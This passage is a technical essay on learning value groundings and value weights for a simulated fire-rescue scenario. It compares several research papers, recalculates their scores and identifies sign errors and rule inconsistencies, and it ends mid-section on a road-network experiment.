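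The algorithm stores only scores, so a second procedure recovers the actions. For each action, it adds the action's own scores to 0.7 times a score pair available in the next state, and looks for a sum that equals the chosen pair before the final multiplication by $1-\gamma$. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate this with the protocol with the highest proximity of the 50, which scores 0.48 on professionalism and 0.74 on proximity. Evacuating matches exactly, while suppressing misses by 0.21, containing by 0.6 and assessing by 1.06, so the protocol begins with an evacuation. The procedure then moves to the next state and repeats the search.

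Osman and colleagues like that this gives trainees several good answers instead of one. Letting a decision-maker choose from scores alone seems riskier, because they can't tell from a pair such as (0.48, 0.74) what condition the firefighter ends up in.

### Two sequences from the same start

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues work through a protocol with three rules: assess first, put the fire out completely before rescuing anyone, and evacuate people once there is no fire. The resulting sequence is called assess-first here. For the highest-proximity protocol, they report only the scores and the opening move, but a sequence that reproduces both scores, called rescue-first here, can be reconstructed from the tables. In the calculations, the fire starts at level 3.

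| Step | Counts for | Assess-first | Prof. | Prox. | Rescue-first | Prof. | Prox. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Assess | 1.0 | −0.5 | Evacuate | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | Contain | 0.8 | 0.2 | Evacuate | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.49 | Contain | 0.8 | 0.2 | Contain | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.343 | Contain | 0.8 | 0.2 | Evacuate | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.240 | Evacuate | 0.9 | 1.0 | Evacuate | 0.6 | 1.0 |
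| 6 | 0.168 | Evacuate | 0.9 | 1.0 | Contain | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.118 | Evacuate | 0.9 | 1.0 | Suppress | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.082 | Evacuate | 0.9 | 1.0 | | | |
| Discounted total | | | 2.77 | 0.41 | | 1.59 | 2.47 |
| Alignment (total × 0.3) | | | 0.83 | 0.12 | | 0.48 | 0.74 |

In rescue-first, the firefighter goes in twice with poor visibility and no equipment ready, and comes out moderately injured. Containing the fire once then lowers it to level 2, where evacuating no longer causes injuries. The firefighter then evacuates the other two people and deals with the rest of the fire.

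Without the pause at step 3, a firefighter who tries to evacuate four times in a row goes from perfect health to slightly injured, then moderately injured, and becomes incapacitated on the third trip. The episode ends there, with one person still inside and the fire as strong as before. The third step scores −1 on both values, which brings the alignments to 0.06 for professionalism and 0.36 for proximity. Rescue-first scores higher on both values. So does a third sequence, contain-first, in which the firefighter contains the fire three times and then evacuates four times without ever assessing, for alignments of 0.79 and 0.39. Trying to evacuate four times in a row is therefore the wrong choice even for someone who cares only about proximity.

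Neither assess-first nor rescue-first dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on the weights. With weight $w$ on professionalism, assess-first has the higher total when

$$0.83w+0.12(1-w) > 0.48w+0.74(1-w)$$

which holds when $w$ is above about 0.64. A firefighter with a weight of 0.7 prefers to assess first, and one with a weight of 0.5 prefers to start the rescue.

At a weight of exactly 0.64 on professionalism, a firefighter free to choose among all three sequences would pick contain-first, which has a total of about 0.64, against 0.57 or 0.58 for assess-first and rescue-first. Contain-first is the best of the three for any weight between about 0.53 and 0.85. What an observer can infer from a choice therefore depends on the alternatives. If a firefighter picks assess-first when the only alternative was rescue-first, the weight on professionalism is above 0.64. If contain-first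 was also available, the same choice puts the weight above 0.85.

### What the counting of time does

The figure of 0.64 also depends on the discount. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues mention an older definition for finite trajectories that takes the plain average of the scores, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues add the scores up without discounting. Applied to the same two sequences, these methods give very different results:

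| Method | Assess-first (prof., prox.) | Rescue-first (prof., prox.) | Weight at which the choice flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted at 0.7 | 0.83, 0.12 | 0.48, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Average per step | 0.88, 0.51 | 0.56, 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Plain sum | 7.0, 4.1 | 3.9, 4.9 | 0.21 |

A firefighter with equal weights would start the rescue at once under the first method and assess first under the other two, even though the firefighter's values are the same. In a plain sum, bringing someone out is worth 1 whether it happens at the first step or the eighth, so assess-first loses only 0.8 on proximity. With a discount of 0.7, the last evacuation counts for 0.08 in assess-first and 0.24 in rescue-first. Most of the urgency in this model comes from the discount, and a weight of 0.5 has no clear meaning until one knows the discount. The designers also do not say how long a step lasts. A discount of 0.7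 might be sensible if each step takes ten minutes, but it would be very steep if each takes ten seconds.

Totals of this kind also favor slower sequences. Most useful actions have positive scores, and scoring stops when the job is done, so an extra step can raise the total. At step 6 of rescue-first, everyone is out and the fire is at level 2. One aggressive suppression would put it out, but the firefighter contains the fire and then suppresses it, which takes one step longer and scores slightly higher on both values (0.477 and 0.742, against 0.442 and 0.740).

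The same thing happens with professionalism. Suppose the firefighter in assess-first puts out the fire, brings out three people, and then prepares the equipment before going back for the fourth. The equipment is no longer needed, but professionalism rises from 0.832 to 0.838. No brigade would consider it more professional to leave the last person waiting. The sequence with this extra step scores higher than assess-first at weights above about 0.64, and contain-first scores higher than assess-first at weights below about 0.85, so no weighting makes assess-first the best choice.

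A small penalty for every step, or a bonus for finishing, could remove this incentive. Either change would alter the grounding, and somebody would have to decide how large the penalty or bonus should be.

### Errors and disagreements in the rules

The papers on this fire don't all describe the same one.

| | Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues | Osman and colleagues | Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, on agents | Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, on societies |
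|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 400 | 400 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Actions | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Good visibility or knowledge when evacuating | Text: raises professionalism. Formula: lowers it by 0.1 | Raises professionalism | Lowers it by 0.1 | Lowers it by 0.1 |
| Evacuating causes an injury | When three conditions hold together | For poor knowledge or unready equipment, and again for a moderate or worse fire | When three conditions hold together | When three conditions hold together |
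| Proximity of suppression | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The most serious problem is that visibility has the wrong sign in the formula. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues reasonably say that evacuating becomes less professional as visibility gets worse, but their formula makes it more professional. In their worked example, the evacuations after the assessment score 0.9, although a firefighter with a clear view and no fire should score 1.

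The error is probably in the program that found the 50 protocols, not only in the write-up, because the reported 0.48 for the highest-proximity protocol matches the reconstructed sequence only if the deduction falls on good visibility. With the sign corrected, rescue-first would score 0.41 on professionalism and assess-first 0.85, and the choice between them would flip at a weight of about 0.58 instead of 0.64.

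Both papers by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues print the same formula, and its sign error has a larger effect without discounting. Suppose a firefighter contains the fire three times, evacuates three people, and only then assesses the situation, prepares the equipment and evacuates the last person. The professionalism scores add up to 7.8. Assessing and preparing first, which is the sensible order, gives only 7.5. With the sign corrected, the original order scores 7.6 and the sensible one 7.9. A learner that recovered the published table perfectly would have learned that a rescue is more professional when the firefighter knows less about the building.

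The injury rule matters more for what a trainee experiences. In the version by Osman and colleagues, a firefighter who evacuates people loses one level of health if knowledge is poor or the equipment is not ready, and another if the fire is moderate or worse. Read literally, this rule incapacitates the firefighter on the second evacuation from the starting state, so rescue-first fails almost immediately. Assess-first also fails, because its firefighter never prepares the equipment, loses a level of health on every trip even with the fire out, and collapses on the third. Preparing the equipment right after the assessment solves this, but changes the alignments to 0.78 and 0.02. The wording may be a loose paraphrase of the original rule, in which all three conditions must hold at once. Osman and colleagues also describe a fire whose intensity changes at random, but the rules they list include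 no such changes.

The fire levels don't quite match their labels either. If "none" is 0, "moderate" is 2, and two containments should put the fire out, but the worked example starts at 3 and needs three. In the tables by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a severe fire is level 5, which suggests counting from 1, but no fire is level 0. The published scores fit a start at level 3 and injuries from level 3 upwards. In the version by Osman and colleagues, a single aggressive suppression puts out a moderate fire. The third containment in assess-first would then target a fire that was already out, which scores −1 on both values.

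The extra states and actions are easier to explain, because the accepted manuscript of the paper on agents mentions a floor level and actions for going upstairs and downstairs, which score 0 on both values. Three floors would turn 400 states into 1,200. But the manuscript's list of state variables and actions leaves out the floors, as does the paper on societies.

One sequence scores higher on proximity than the supposed maximum of 0.74, for no obvious reason. The firefighter evacuates one person, suppresses the fire, evacuates the other three and suppresses the fire again. The rules published by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues allow this sequence, which leaves the firefighter moderately injured, as rescue-first does. It scores 0.46 and 0.75, with the second score measuring proximity. Either the program follows a rule that the paper omits or the list of 50 protocols is incomplete. If suppression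 is worth 0.7 on proximity, as in the paper on societies, the gap widens, with the sequence scoring 0.80 against a maximum of 0.75.

The scores also omit parts of the designers' descriptions of the values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give containing a fire only with adequate equipment as an example of professionalism, yet containing a fire scores 0.8 for professionalism whether or not the equipment is ready. Lacking equipment doesn't lower the professionalism score for evacuation either, only for aggressive suppression.

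Both groups link to public code, and where a paper's text differs from its code, the code determines what a simulated firefighter does. Anyone who reuses this simulation should check that their version reproduces (0.83, 0.12) and (0.48, 0.74), then decide whether to keep the sign error. Keeping it does little harm when testing a learning method, since any table can serve as the hidden answer, but the table has to be right if it is used to tell a recruit that a rescue was unprofessional.

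### Other standards of correctness

Fire services can already judge a rescue more simply, without scores, by checking whether the firefighter followed the written procedure. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define a norm as a statement that an action is forbidden, permitted or obligatory in a given state, so a program can check a trajectory against the norms step by step. Under the three rules of the worked example, assess-first complies and rescue-first breaks the rules with its first action.

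Checking compliance with procedure is a poor guide to how much a violation matters. Containing the fire first breaks the rule about assessing, but nobody gets hurt and everyone gets out a step sooner. Evacuating four times in a row breaks the same rule and ends with an incapacitated firefighter. Osman and colleagues add that protocols often don't settle what to do in a crisis. An instruction to fight the fire aggressively may be right in one building but reckless in another that is about to collapse. They also want to use alignment scores to improve the protocols, which requires a standard independent of those protocols.

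Counting lives saved instead would hardly distinguish between the options in this simulation, because assess-first, contain-first and rescue-first all save four people. People come out at step 6.5 on average under assess-first, 5.5 under contain-first and 3 under rescue-first, but waiting doesn't harm anyone in the building. The main argument for proximity, that delay can kill, therefore doesn't apply to this fire. The designers represented urgency only in the scores and the discount.

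A small change would fix this. Suppose each person inside has a 5% chance of dying during every step that begins with the fire burning, unless the firefighter brings them out in that step. Assess-first would then save about 3.3 people on average, contain-first 3.4 and rescue-first 3.6. One could weigh the extra survivors against the firefighter's injuries, and the conflict between the two values would come from the fire itself. The number of lives saved would still be a bad way to judge a single rescue, because with random deaths a reckless firefighter would sometimes save more people than a careful one. Over many simulated fires, it would be a useful check on the scores, because if a protocol rated highly for proximity kept losing people, something would be wrong with the ratings.

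The third alternative is to ask experts. Osman and colleagues expect experts to disagree about what abstract values mean in practice, and suggest combining their views with methods from social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective one. In their paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues provide a measure of agreement called *coherence*, which is 1 minus the average share of the experts' comparisons that a proposed grounding contradicts. If three experts each compare ten pairs of rescues for professionalism, and the score table matches them on ten, nine and eight pairs, its coherence is 0.9.

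An easy way to catch the sign error would have been to show some firefighters two evacuations that differ only in visibility and ask which is more professional. If most of them chose the one with the clear view, the table would be wrong about that pair. Nobody would have to decide whether an action deserves 0.9 or 1.

Coherence checks only the order of the scores, but weighing the values depends on the size of the differences between them. Experts may all agree that rescue-first serves proximity better than assess-first, but that is consistent with scores of 0.74 and 0.12 or with scores of 0.20 and 0.12. With the second pair, the choice between the two sequences would flip at a weight of about 0.19 instead of 0.64. To determine the size of the differences, experts would have to say how much better one rescue is than another, which is harder to judge and likely to produce less agreement.

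Agreement within one brigade also doesn't carry over to others. Osman and colleagues report that many fire services in Ecuador traditionally emphasise self-sacrifice, while the Catalan Fire Brigade explicitly puts the safety of its firefighters first. The rescue-first sequence gets everyone out early, but the rescuer is injured twice. Experts in Ecuador could all judge that sequence correct while experts in Catalonia all judge it incorrect.

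## Learning what each value means from comparisons

A brigade that wants to base its grounding on its own experts' judgement, rather than on numbers the designers chose, needs evidence about one value at a time. It could record someone who cares only about professionalism, but demonstrations don't show how a person ranks the options they never choose.

This gap matters more with several values, because an option that comes second on each value can still be the best overall. Contain-first comes second to assess-first on professionalism and to rescue-first on proximity, but it has the highest total of the three for a wide range of weights. Somebody who cared only about professionalism would choose assess-first, and somebody who cared only about proximity would choose rescue-first. Neither choice would show how close contain-first comes on either value, which the weighted sum depends on.

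Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore learn the grounding from comparisons of trajectories, including bad ones. They adapt Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method for training a policy from human preferences, but they are mainly interested in the scores the method learns along the way.

### How a comparison becomes a score

For each value, the data consist of entries $(\tau,\tau',y)$, where $y$ is a number between 0 and 1. An answer of 0.5 means that both trajectories serve the value equally well. The closer $y$ is to 1, the bigger the advantage of $\tau$, and the closer it is to 0, the bigger the advantage of $\tau'$. The exact number comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

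$$y=\frac{e^{A(\tau)}}{e^{A(\tau)}+e^{A(\tau')}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(A(\tau)-A(\tau'))}}$$

Here $A(\tau)$ is the trajectory's true total on the value. Researchers usually interpret the result as the probability that somebody prefers $\tau$, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat it as a fixed measure of how much better $\tau$ is.

In the second form of the formula, $y$ depends only on the gap between the totals. This method adds up scores without discounting, so assess-first has 7.0 on professionalism and rescue-first has 3.9. The gap of 3.1 gives $y=0.957$. On proximity the totals are 4.1 and 4.9, so the gap is $-0.8$ and $y=0.31$. The gap can also be calculated from $y$ as $\ln\frac{y}{1-y}$, so a $y$ of 0.957 means a gap of 3.1.

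Learning then goes through these steps, separately for each value:

1. A neural network takes a description of one state and one action and produces a score.
2. The program scores every step of both trajectories in a pair and adds up the scores for each.
3. It puts the two totals into the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the network's own answer, $p$.
4. It measures how far $p$ is from $y$ with the cross-entropy loss, $-\big(y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\big)$, averaged over a batch of pairs.
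5. It adjusts the network slightly to reduce the loss, and moves on to another batch.

For the professionalism pair, the loss is 0.69 when the network gives both options equal probability ($p=0.5$). It falls to 0.18 at $p=0.957$ and rises to 0.21 if the network overshoots to 0.99. Graded answers therefore train the network to predict the size of the gap between the options as well as their order.

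### What the method guarantees

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove three propositions about when the learned scores are good enough. One concerns the trajectories in the data. If the network can represent the true scores and training reaches the lowest possible loss, the learned total for each of these trajectories equals its true total plus the same constant. This requires a chain of comparisons between any two of them. Each answer gives the gap between two totals, so the gap between $A$ and $C$ can be found by adding the gap between $A$ and $B$ to the gap between $B$ and $C$. If experts compared rescues from flats with each other, and rescues from hospitals with each other, but never a flat with a hospital, the learner could raise every hospital total by 10 without contradicting any answer.

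Adding the same constant to every trajectory's score does no harm, because it cancels when two trajectories are compared. Rescaling the scores is riskier. Under the proposition about scale, the learned totals for each value can be the true totals multiplied by a positive factor, plus a constant. The constant can differ between values, but the factor must be the same for all of them. Any set of weights then gives the same ranking of trajectories as it would with the true scores.

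This fails if the scores are not all scaled by a common factor, just as the driver's route changed when only the fuel scores were halved. If the learner doubles every proximity score and leaves professionalism alone, the weight on professionalism must exceed 0.34, instead of 0.21, for assess-first to beat rescue-first. Exact graded answers prevent this because they fix the size of each gap between scores.

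The last proposition shows how little data can be enough if the score of a step is a weighted sum of $p$ features, such as the fuel and time that a stretch of road takes. Comparisons among $p+1$ well-chosen trajectories then determine the score of every possible step, including steps that none of those trajectories contains. Each comparison gives one equation for the $p$ unknown weights, and $p$ independent equations determine them, so four routes are enough for three features. The trajectories are well chosen if they make the equations independent (formally, if the matrix of their feature totals, with a column of ones added, has rank $p+1$). If fuel use rises in strict proportion to time on all four routes, no comparison among them can separate their weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues expect to need far more data in practice, since nobody knows in advance whether the scores are linear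 or which trajectories to pick.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that if people compare trajectories by their expected total reward, even perfect comparisons cannot distinguish a fixed reward from a random one with the same average. Most applications need only the average, but a fire brigade that wants a decent result in every fire would need to know more.

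### How fine the answers would have to be

All this assumes that somebody can supply $y$. In the experiments, a program calculates it from the hidden scores, to as many decimal places as the computer stores. A person would have to report it, and the formula squeezes large gaps into a very narrow range:

| Gap between the totals | $y$ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 |
| 0.8 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 0.953 |
| 4.6 | 0.990 |
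| 6 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.99995 |

Doubling the gap from 3 to 6 changes an expert's answer by less than five percentage points. If the expert answers in whole percentages, an answer of 99% covers every gap from about 4.2 to 5.3, and anything larger rounds to 100%, which corresponds to an infinite gap. Gaps this large are probably common in the training data, where trajectories are 50 steps long and a single pointless action loses a full point.

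Dividing every gap by 5 before applying the formula would help. A gap of 3 then gives an answer of 0.65 and a gap of 6 gives 0.77, and the proposition about scale permits this as long as both values use the same divisor. But a gap of 0.1 gives 0.505, which nobody could tell from a tie. The expert would also still have to know what "0.65 more professional" means. A fire officer can say that one rescue was much more professional than another, but has no reason to express this on a logistic curve.

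### Plain better-or-worse answers

It is much easier to ask which of two trajectories is better, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do this in their paper on societies. The answer $y$ is 1, 0, or 0.5 for a tie, so it doesn't show how much better one trajectory is. When $y=1$, the loss is 0.049 if the gap between the two trajectories' scores is 3, and 0.002 if the gap is 6. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so something other than the data has to stop the scores from spreading apart.

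Label smoothing, a standard trick against overfitting, is one thing that stops them. Here it replaces 1 and 0 with 0.9 and 0.1. An answer of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of 2.2, so the learner treats every "better" as if it meant a gap of 2.2, whether the true gap was 0.1 or 20.

The learner still recovers the order of the trajectories fairly well. On pairs of simulated rescues that it had not trained on, the best of three methods agreed with the true grounding 96.7% of the time for professionalism and 95.1% for proximity. The other two agreed between 86% and 92% of the time. But the best method needs new comparisons throughout training. With the paper's listed settings, 11 simulated firefighters each judge 300 pairs every 500 steps for 200,000 steps, or about 1.3 million judgments in total. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications would need to use fewer queries.

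Learned scores can be in the right order but on the wrong scale. Suppose again that the learned proximity scores are twice too large. If a firefighter's true weights are 0.3 for professionalism and 0.7 for proximity, the learner can make identical predictions with weights of 0.46 and 0.54, but a training officer who reads those weights will think the firefighter values the two almost equally. Weights learned on the same stretched scale can still show which of two firefighters leans more towards proximity, but not whether either one cares more about proximity than about professionalism.

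The spacing *within* a value causes worse trouble. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, give a small counterexample with three options and two values. On the first value a person ranks the options $e_1$, $e_3$, $e_2$, from best to worst, and on the second value $e_2$, $e_3$, $e_1$. Overall, the person prefers $e_1$ to $e_2$ and $e_2$ to $e_3$. Two groundings fit the value-by-value answers perfectly:

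| Option | Grounding 1 | Grounding 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $e_2$ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| $e_3$ | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |

With grounding 1, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which is the right order. With grounding 2, no weights produce this order. Putting $e_1$ above $e_2$ requires $w_1>w_2$, but putting $e_2$ above $e_3$ requires $w_2>0.3w_1+0.7w_2$, which simplifies to $w_2>w_1$. A learner that arrived at grounding 2 would wrongly infer that no weighted sum fits the person's choices, when the error is in its scores.

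They solve this by learning the meanings and the weights together. Among sets of meanings that fit the value-by-value answers equally well, the learner looks for one that also lets weights reproduce people's overall choices. They tested this on real data from Switzerland, in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train connections. With one set of weights for everyone, learning the two together reproduced 80.7% of the choices, compared with 75.0% for learning the meanings first and the weights afterwards.

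However, nobody asked these travellers what the values meant to them. The researchers assumed three values (time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort) and generated the value-by-value answers by rule. A connection counted as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter wait between trains. In the 28% of cases where only one of these was better, they left the comfort ranking to the learner. The learned weights were 0.99 for comfort and almost nothing for time or cost. The researchers suspect this happened because "comfort" in the undecided cases could mean whatever best predicted the travellers' choices. The weights therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that Swiss travellers don't care about ticket prices.

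This is the risk of using overall choices to learn what each value means. The weighted sum fits the choices better, but partly because the training distorts the values. Ignoring the values altogether is no better an option. A network that did so reproduced 96.4% of the choices, but its scores agreed with the value-by-value answers about half the time or less, no better than chance.

### Rating scales as a compromise

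When exact values of $y$ are unavailable, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking people to rate each trajectory from 1 to some number $X$ and using the ratings in place of the true totals in the Bradley-Terry formula. Ratings of 5 and 2, for example, would give $y=0.953$. Raters never see the logistic curve. Any two ratings form a comparison, so 9,000 ratings would be enough to compare any two of 9,000 trajectories.

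But the choice of $X$ now determines the scale. The best and worst rescues differ by 4 on a five-point scale and by 9 on a ten-point one. Using the same $X$ for both values makes the distance from worst to best equal on professionalism and proximity, even if the rescues really differ much more on one than on the other. Suppose an officer has seen only assess-first and rescue-first and uses the full five points. The ratings are 5 and 1 on professionalism, and 1 and 5 on proximity. Both gaps are 4, although the true ones are 3.1 and 0.8. This moves the weight at which the choice flips from 0.21 to 0.5. An officer who has also watched some disastrous rescues might rate assess-first and rescue-first equal on proximity, which would erase the true gap of 0.8.

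Showing every rater the same reference rescues, from terrible to excellent, before they start would make their ratings more comparable. It would not establish whether the distance from worst to best is the same for both values. How those distances compare is set by convention, and anyone who reports the weights should state the convention alongside them.

Another suggestion is to collect plain answers from many people and use the share who prefer $\tau$ as $y$. This measures how much people agree, not how much better $\tau$ is. If two evacuations differ only in visibility, every firefighter might call the one with the clear view more professional. The share would then be 100% and the implied gap infinite, though the designers meant a difference of 0.1.

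Rating scales are the more promising of the two because they carry some information about size. The evidence for them in this setting is thin, since Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues only cite another group's success with ratings in reinforcement learning and do not try them in the fire simulation. A simple test would be to round the hidden totals to five levels, train on those, and measure how much accuracy drops.

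### The grounding experiment

The experiment used exact answers and the larger version of the fire, with 1,200 states and seven actions. For each value, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues generated 9,000 trajectories of 50 steps. At each step, the simulated firefighter took a random action with probability 0.8 and otherwise took the action that best served the value. They formed 10,000 pairs from these trajectories, keeping the chain of comparisons that the theory requires. Linking 9,000 trajectories takes at least 8,999 comparisons, so the chain needed most of the pairs. The network had hidden layers of 50, 100 and 50 neurons. They trained it for 200 iterations and repeated everything with ten random seeds.

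To test the result, they drew 1,000 random pairs of trajectories and checked, for six sets of weights, whether the learned scores ranked each pair as the true scores did. Totals within 0.04 of each other counted as a tie. Agreement ranged from 98.7%, with all the weight on proximity, to 99.5%, with all of it on professionalism. In a second simulation, where drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network, 7,000 pairs from 2,500 trajectories were enough for 100% agreement with every set of weights they tried.

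The difference comes from how the scores depend on the inputs. In the road domain, the network receives the fuel, discomfort and travel time of a stretch of road, and the true score for each value is one of these numbers with a minus sign, so the network only has to learn which one. In the fire domain, the effect of one input depends on the others, so no weighted sum of separate features can express the scores. For example, good knowledge of the building lowers the professionalism score of an evacuation by 0.1, has no effect on the score for containing the fire, and changes the score for a further update of that knowledge from +1 to −1.

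Incapacitation is harder still for the network to learn, because scores drop suddenly and only when four conditions hold together. For example, an evacuation at fire level 3 with poor knowledge and unready equipment scores 0.4 on professionalism and 1 on proximity if the firefighter is healthy or slightly injured, but −1 on both if the firefighter is already moderately injured.

Given this, about 99% agreement shows that an ordinary network can reconstruct a complicated hidden table from totals, without access to the scores of individual steps. But the trajectories repeat the same situations more often than real fires do. The table has 8,400 combinations of state and action, and the trajectories contain 450,000 steps, or more than 50 per combination on average.

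The network also had the correct range built in. Its output function only produces scores between −1 and 1, the exact range of the true scores, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give this as the reason the learned scores fall in the right range. This matters because all the training trajectories have the same length. Adding 0.1 to every step's score would raise each total by 5 and leave every comparison unchanged, but it would favour an eight-step rescue over a seven-step one. The fixed range rules out such a shift because the true scores already reach both ends. With human experts, nobody would know the right range beforehand.

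Random pairs are also an easy test because trajectories full of random actions often differ a lot. A trainer is more likely to ask about two sensible rescues, which can be much closer. Under the published table, for example, preparing before the last evacuation and preparing at the start differ by only 0.3 on professionalism. Over eight steps, an error of 0.04 per step could reverse their ranking. A separate accuracy figure for close pairs of competent rescues would be more informative than the overall 99%.

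### One meaning for everybody

Pooling the comparisons makes sense only if people mean roughly the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume this throughout. In both of their papers on the fire, all the simulated firefighters share one table, so the assumption is true by construction and the experiments do not test it.

In the study of train travellers, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give three reasons for assuming that people share the same meaning of each value. They cite sociologists such as Durkheim and Parsons, who held that people absorb their values from the society they grow up in. They also argue that comparing two people's weights is pointless if the weights refer to different meanings. Finally, a shared meaning saves work, since ten experts can supply 1,000 comparisons each instead of 10,000. They accept that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies.

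When it does fail, the learner can mistake a difference in meaning for a difference in priorities. Suppose that six of ten officers consider assess-first more professional, perhaps because they admire composure, and four consider rescue-first more professional, perhaps because they admire a quick decision. A network trained on their plain answers learns $y=0.6$, a gap of 0.4 in favour of assess-first, which is a mild preference that none of the officers holds. Suppose one of the four, who puts professionalism above everything, then chooses rescue-first. With the learned professionalism gap of 0.4 and the true proximity gap of 0.8, the learner infers that this officer's weight on professionalism is below about 0.66, when it is really close to 1.

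Coherence, the average share of people's comparisons that the grounding matches, gives some warning that people mean different things by the same word, but an average can hide this. Coherence is 0.9 if ten officers each disagree with the grounding on one comparison in ten, which may be carelessness. It is also 0.9 if nine officers agree with the grounding on every comparison and the tenth agrees on none, in which case the tenth clearly means something else by the word. Reporting coherence for each person would separate the two cases without further data collection, since the data already record who gave which answer.

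A brigade can also create a shared meaning for each value. Osman and colleagues recommend that its members discuss what the value requires in practice, and then tie it to behaviour that a simulator can detect. Teamwork, for instance, might include passing on critical information by radio within a set time, or covering a colleague who enters a room.

Whether a value should have a single meaning for everyone depends on the purpose. If a simulator is meant to teach recruits what the Catalan Fire Brigade expects, the brigade may define professionalism as it likes, and a recruit who understands it differently should learn the brigade's definition. If the aim is to find out what a recruit values, that includes what the recruit means by professionalism, which a grounding learned from colleagues may misrepresent.

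## Learning how a person weighs the values

Once every action in the simulated fire has a score for each value, the next step is to estimate how much weight a firefighter gives each value. Osman and colleagues want their simulator to show trainees which value they put first in practice and whether that fits the brigade's priorities. This requires accurate weights. A simulator could predict every move correctly and still give a trainee the wrong feedback, for example by reporting a weight of 0.4 on professionalism when the true weight is 0.7.

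### Matching a demonstrator's behaviour

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the weights with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people choose well most of the time but not always. The simulated person takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking $a$ if they keep choosing in the same noisy way, plus a bonus for randomness, or entropy, in their later choices. The method gets its name from this entropy term. If $Q$ is higher by 1 for one action than for another, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to take the action with the higher $Q$.

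The learner already has the score tables and knows how each action changes the fire. It looks for the weights in a loop:

1. Count how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state.
2. Guess a weight for each value.
3. Use the weights to combine each action's scores into a single reward.
4. Compute the noisy policy that this reward implies.
5. Compute how often that policy would take each action in each state.
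6. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference between the two sets of counts, and return to step 3.

For value $i$, the adjustment is

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i-\lambda\sum_{s,a}\big(\hat\mu(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\big)R_i(s,a)$$

where $\mu$ stands for the demonstrator's counts, $\hat\mu$ for the learner's, and $\lambda$ for the size of the step. The sum is simply the learner's average total on value $i$ minus the demonstrator's. With two values, thousands of counts therefore affect the weights only through two totals.

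Suppose the demonstrator's weights are 0.8 on professionalism and 0.2 on proximity, and the learner's current guess is 0.4 and 0.6. In the published results, firefighters with the demonstrator's weights average 4.78 on professionalism and 3.05 on proximity, while those with the learner's weights average 4.53 and 3.28. The learner's firefighter therefore scores 0.25 too low on professionalism and 0.23 too high on proximity. The learner raises the professionalism weight and lowers the proximity weight in proportion to these gaps, and stops once both scores match the demonstrator's.

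The weights in this loop don't have to sum to one. Doubling both weights doubles the difference in reward between any two actions, so the model predicts that the person will choose the better action more often. The sum of the weights therefore measures how consistently the person chooses, and their ratio shows the person's priorities.

### Six firefighters

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried this on six simulated firefighters, with weights on professionalism of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. When the learner used the designers' own score tables, it recovered all six weights to three decimal places. When it used the tables it had learned from comparisons, its estimates were off by at most 0.002. For every firefighter, the learned scores and weights ranked more than 99% of 1,000 random pairs of trajectories in the same order as the hidden scores and weights.

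They also report that the average error in the visit counts ended below 0.005. This is weak evidence of a close match, because the average covers 8,400 combinations of state and action, and a trajectory has only 50 steps. If the counts add up to 50, even two policies with nothing in common would differ by only about 0.012 on average. The totals are better evidence, because on both values the learned policies' averages are within about 0.02 of the demonstrators'.

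Two features of the experiment made the task easier than it would be with people. First, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues computed the visit counts from each demonstrator's true policy rather than from a sample of trajectories, so the learner in effect watched an unlimited number of rescues. They note that a real application would have to estimate the counts from recorded trajectories. Second, the demonstrators chose by the same noisy rule that the learner assumed.

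The published averages allow a rough estimate of how accurately the weight can be inferred from a finite number of rescues. As the weight on professionalism goes from 0 to 1, the average difference between a firefighter's two totals grows from 0.75 to 1.98, an increase of 1.23. Under this choice rule, and with weights that sum to one, 1.23 is also roughly the variance of that difference from one rescue to the next. The standard error of the inferred weight is therefore about $0.9/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ rescues, which is 0.09 after 100 rescues and 0.03 after 1,000. A standard error of 0.002 would take about 200,000 rescues.

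A trainee could plausibly complete 100 short rescues in a simulator. An error of 0.09 is small enough to distinguish a firefighter with a weight of 0.3 from one with a weight of 0.7, but not one with 0.5 from one with 0.6.

### Good predictions from the wrong weights

The road experiment went differently. The simulated drivers in Shanghai weigh three values: sustainability (fuel), comfort and efficiency (travel time). Unlike the firefighters, the drivers have no noise in their choices and always take the best route. For all ten sets of weights that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried, the learner ended up reproducing the drivers' routes exactly, apart from ties. The weights it found were often wrong:

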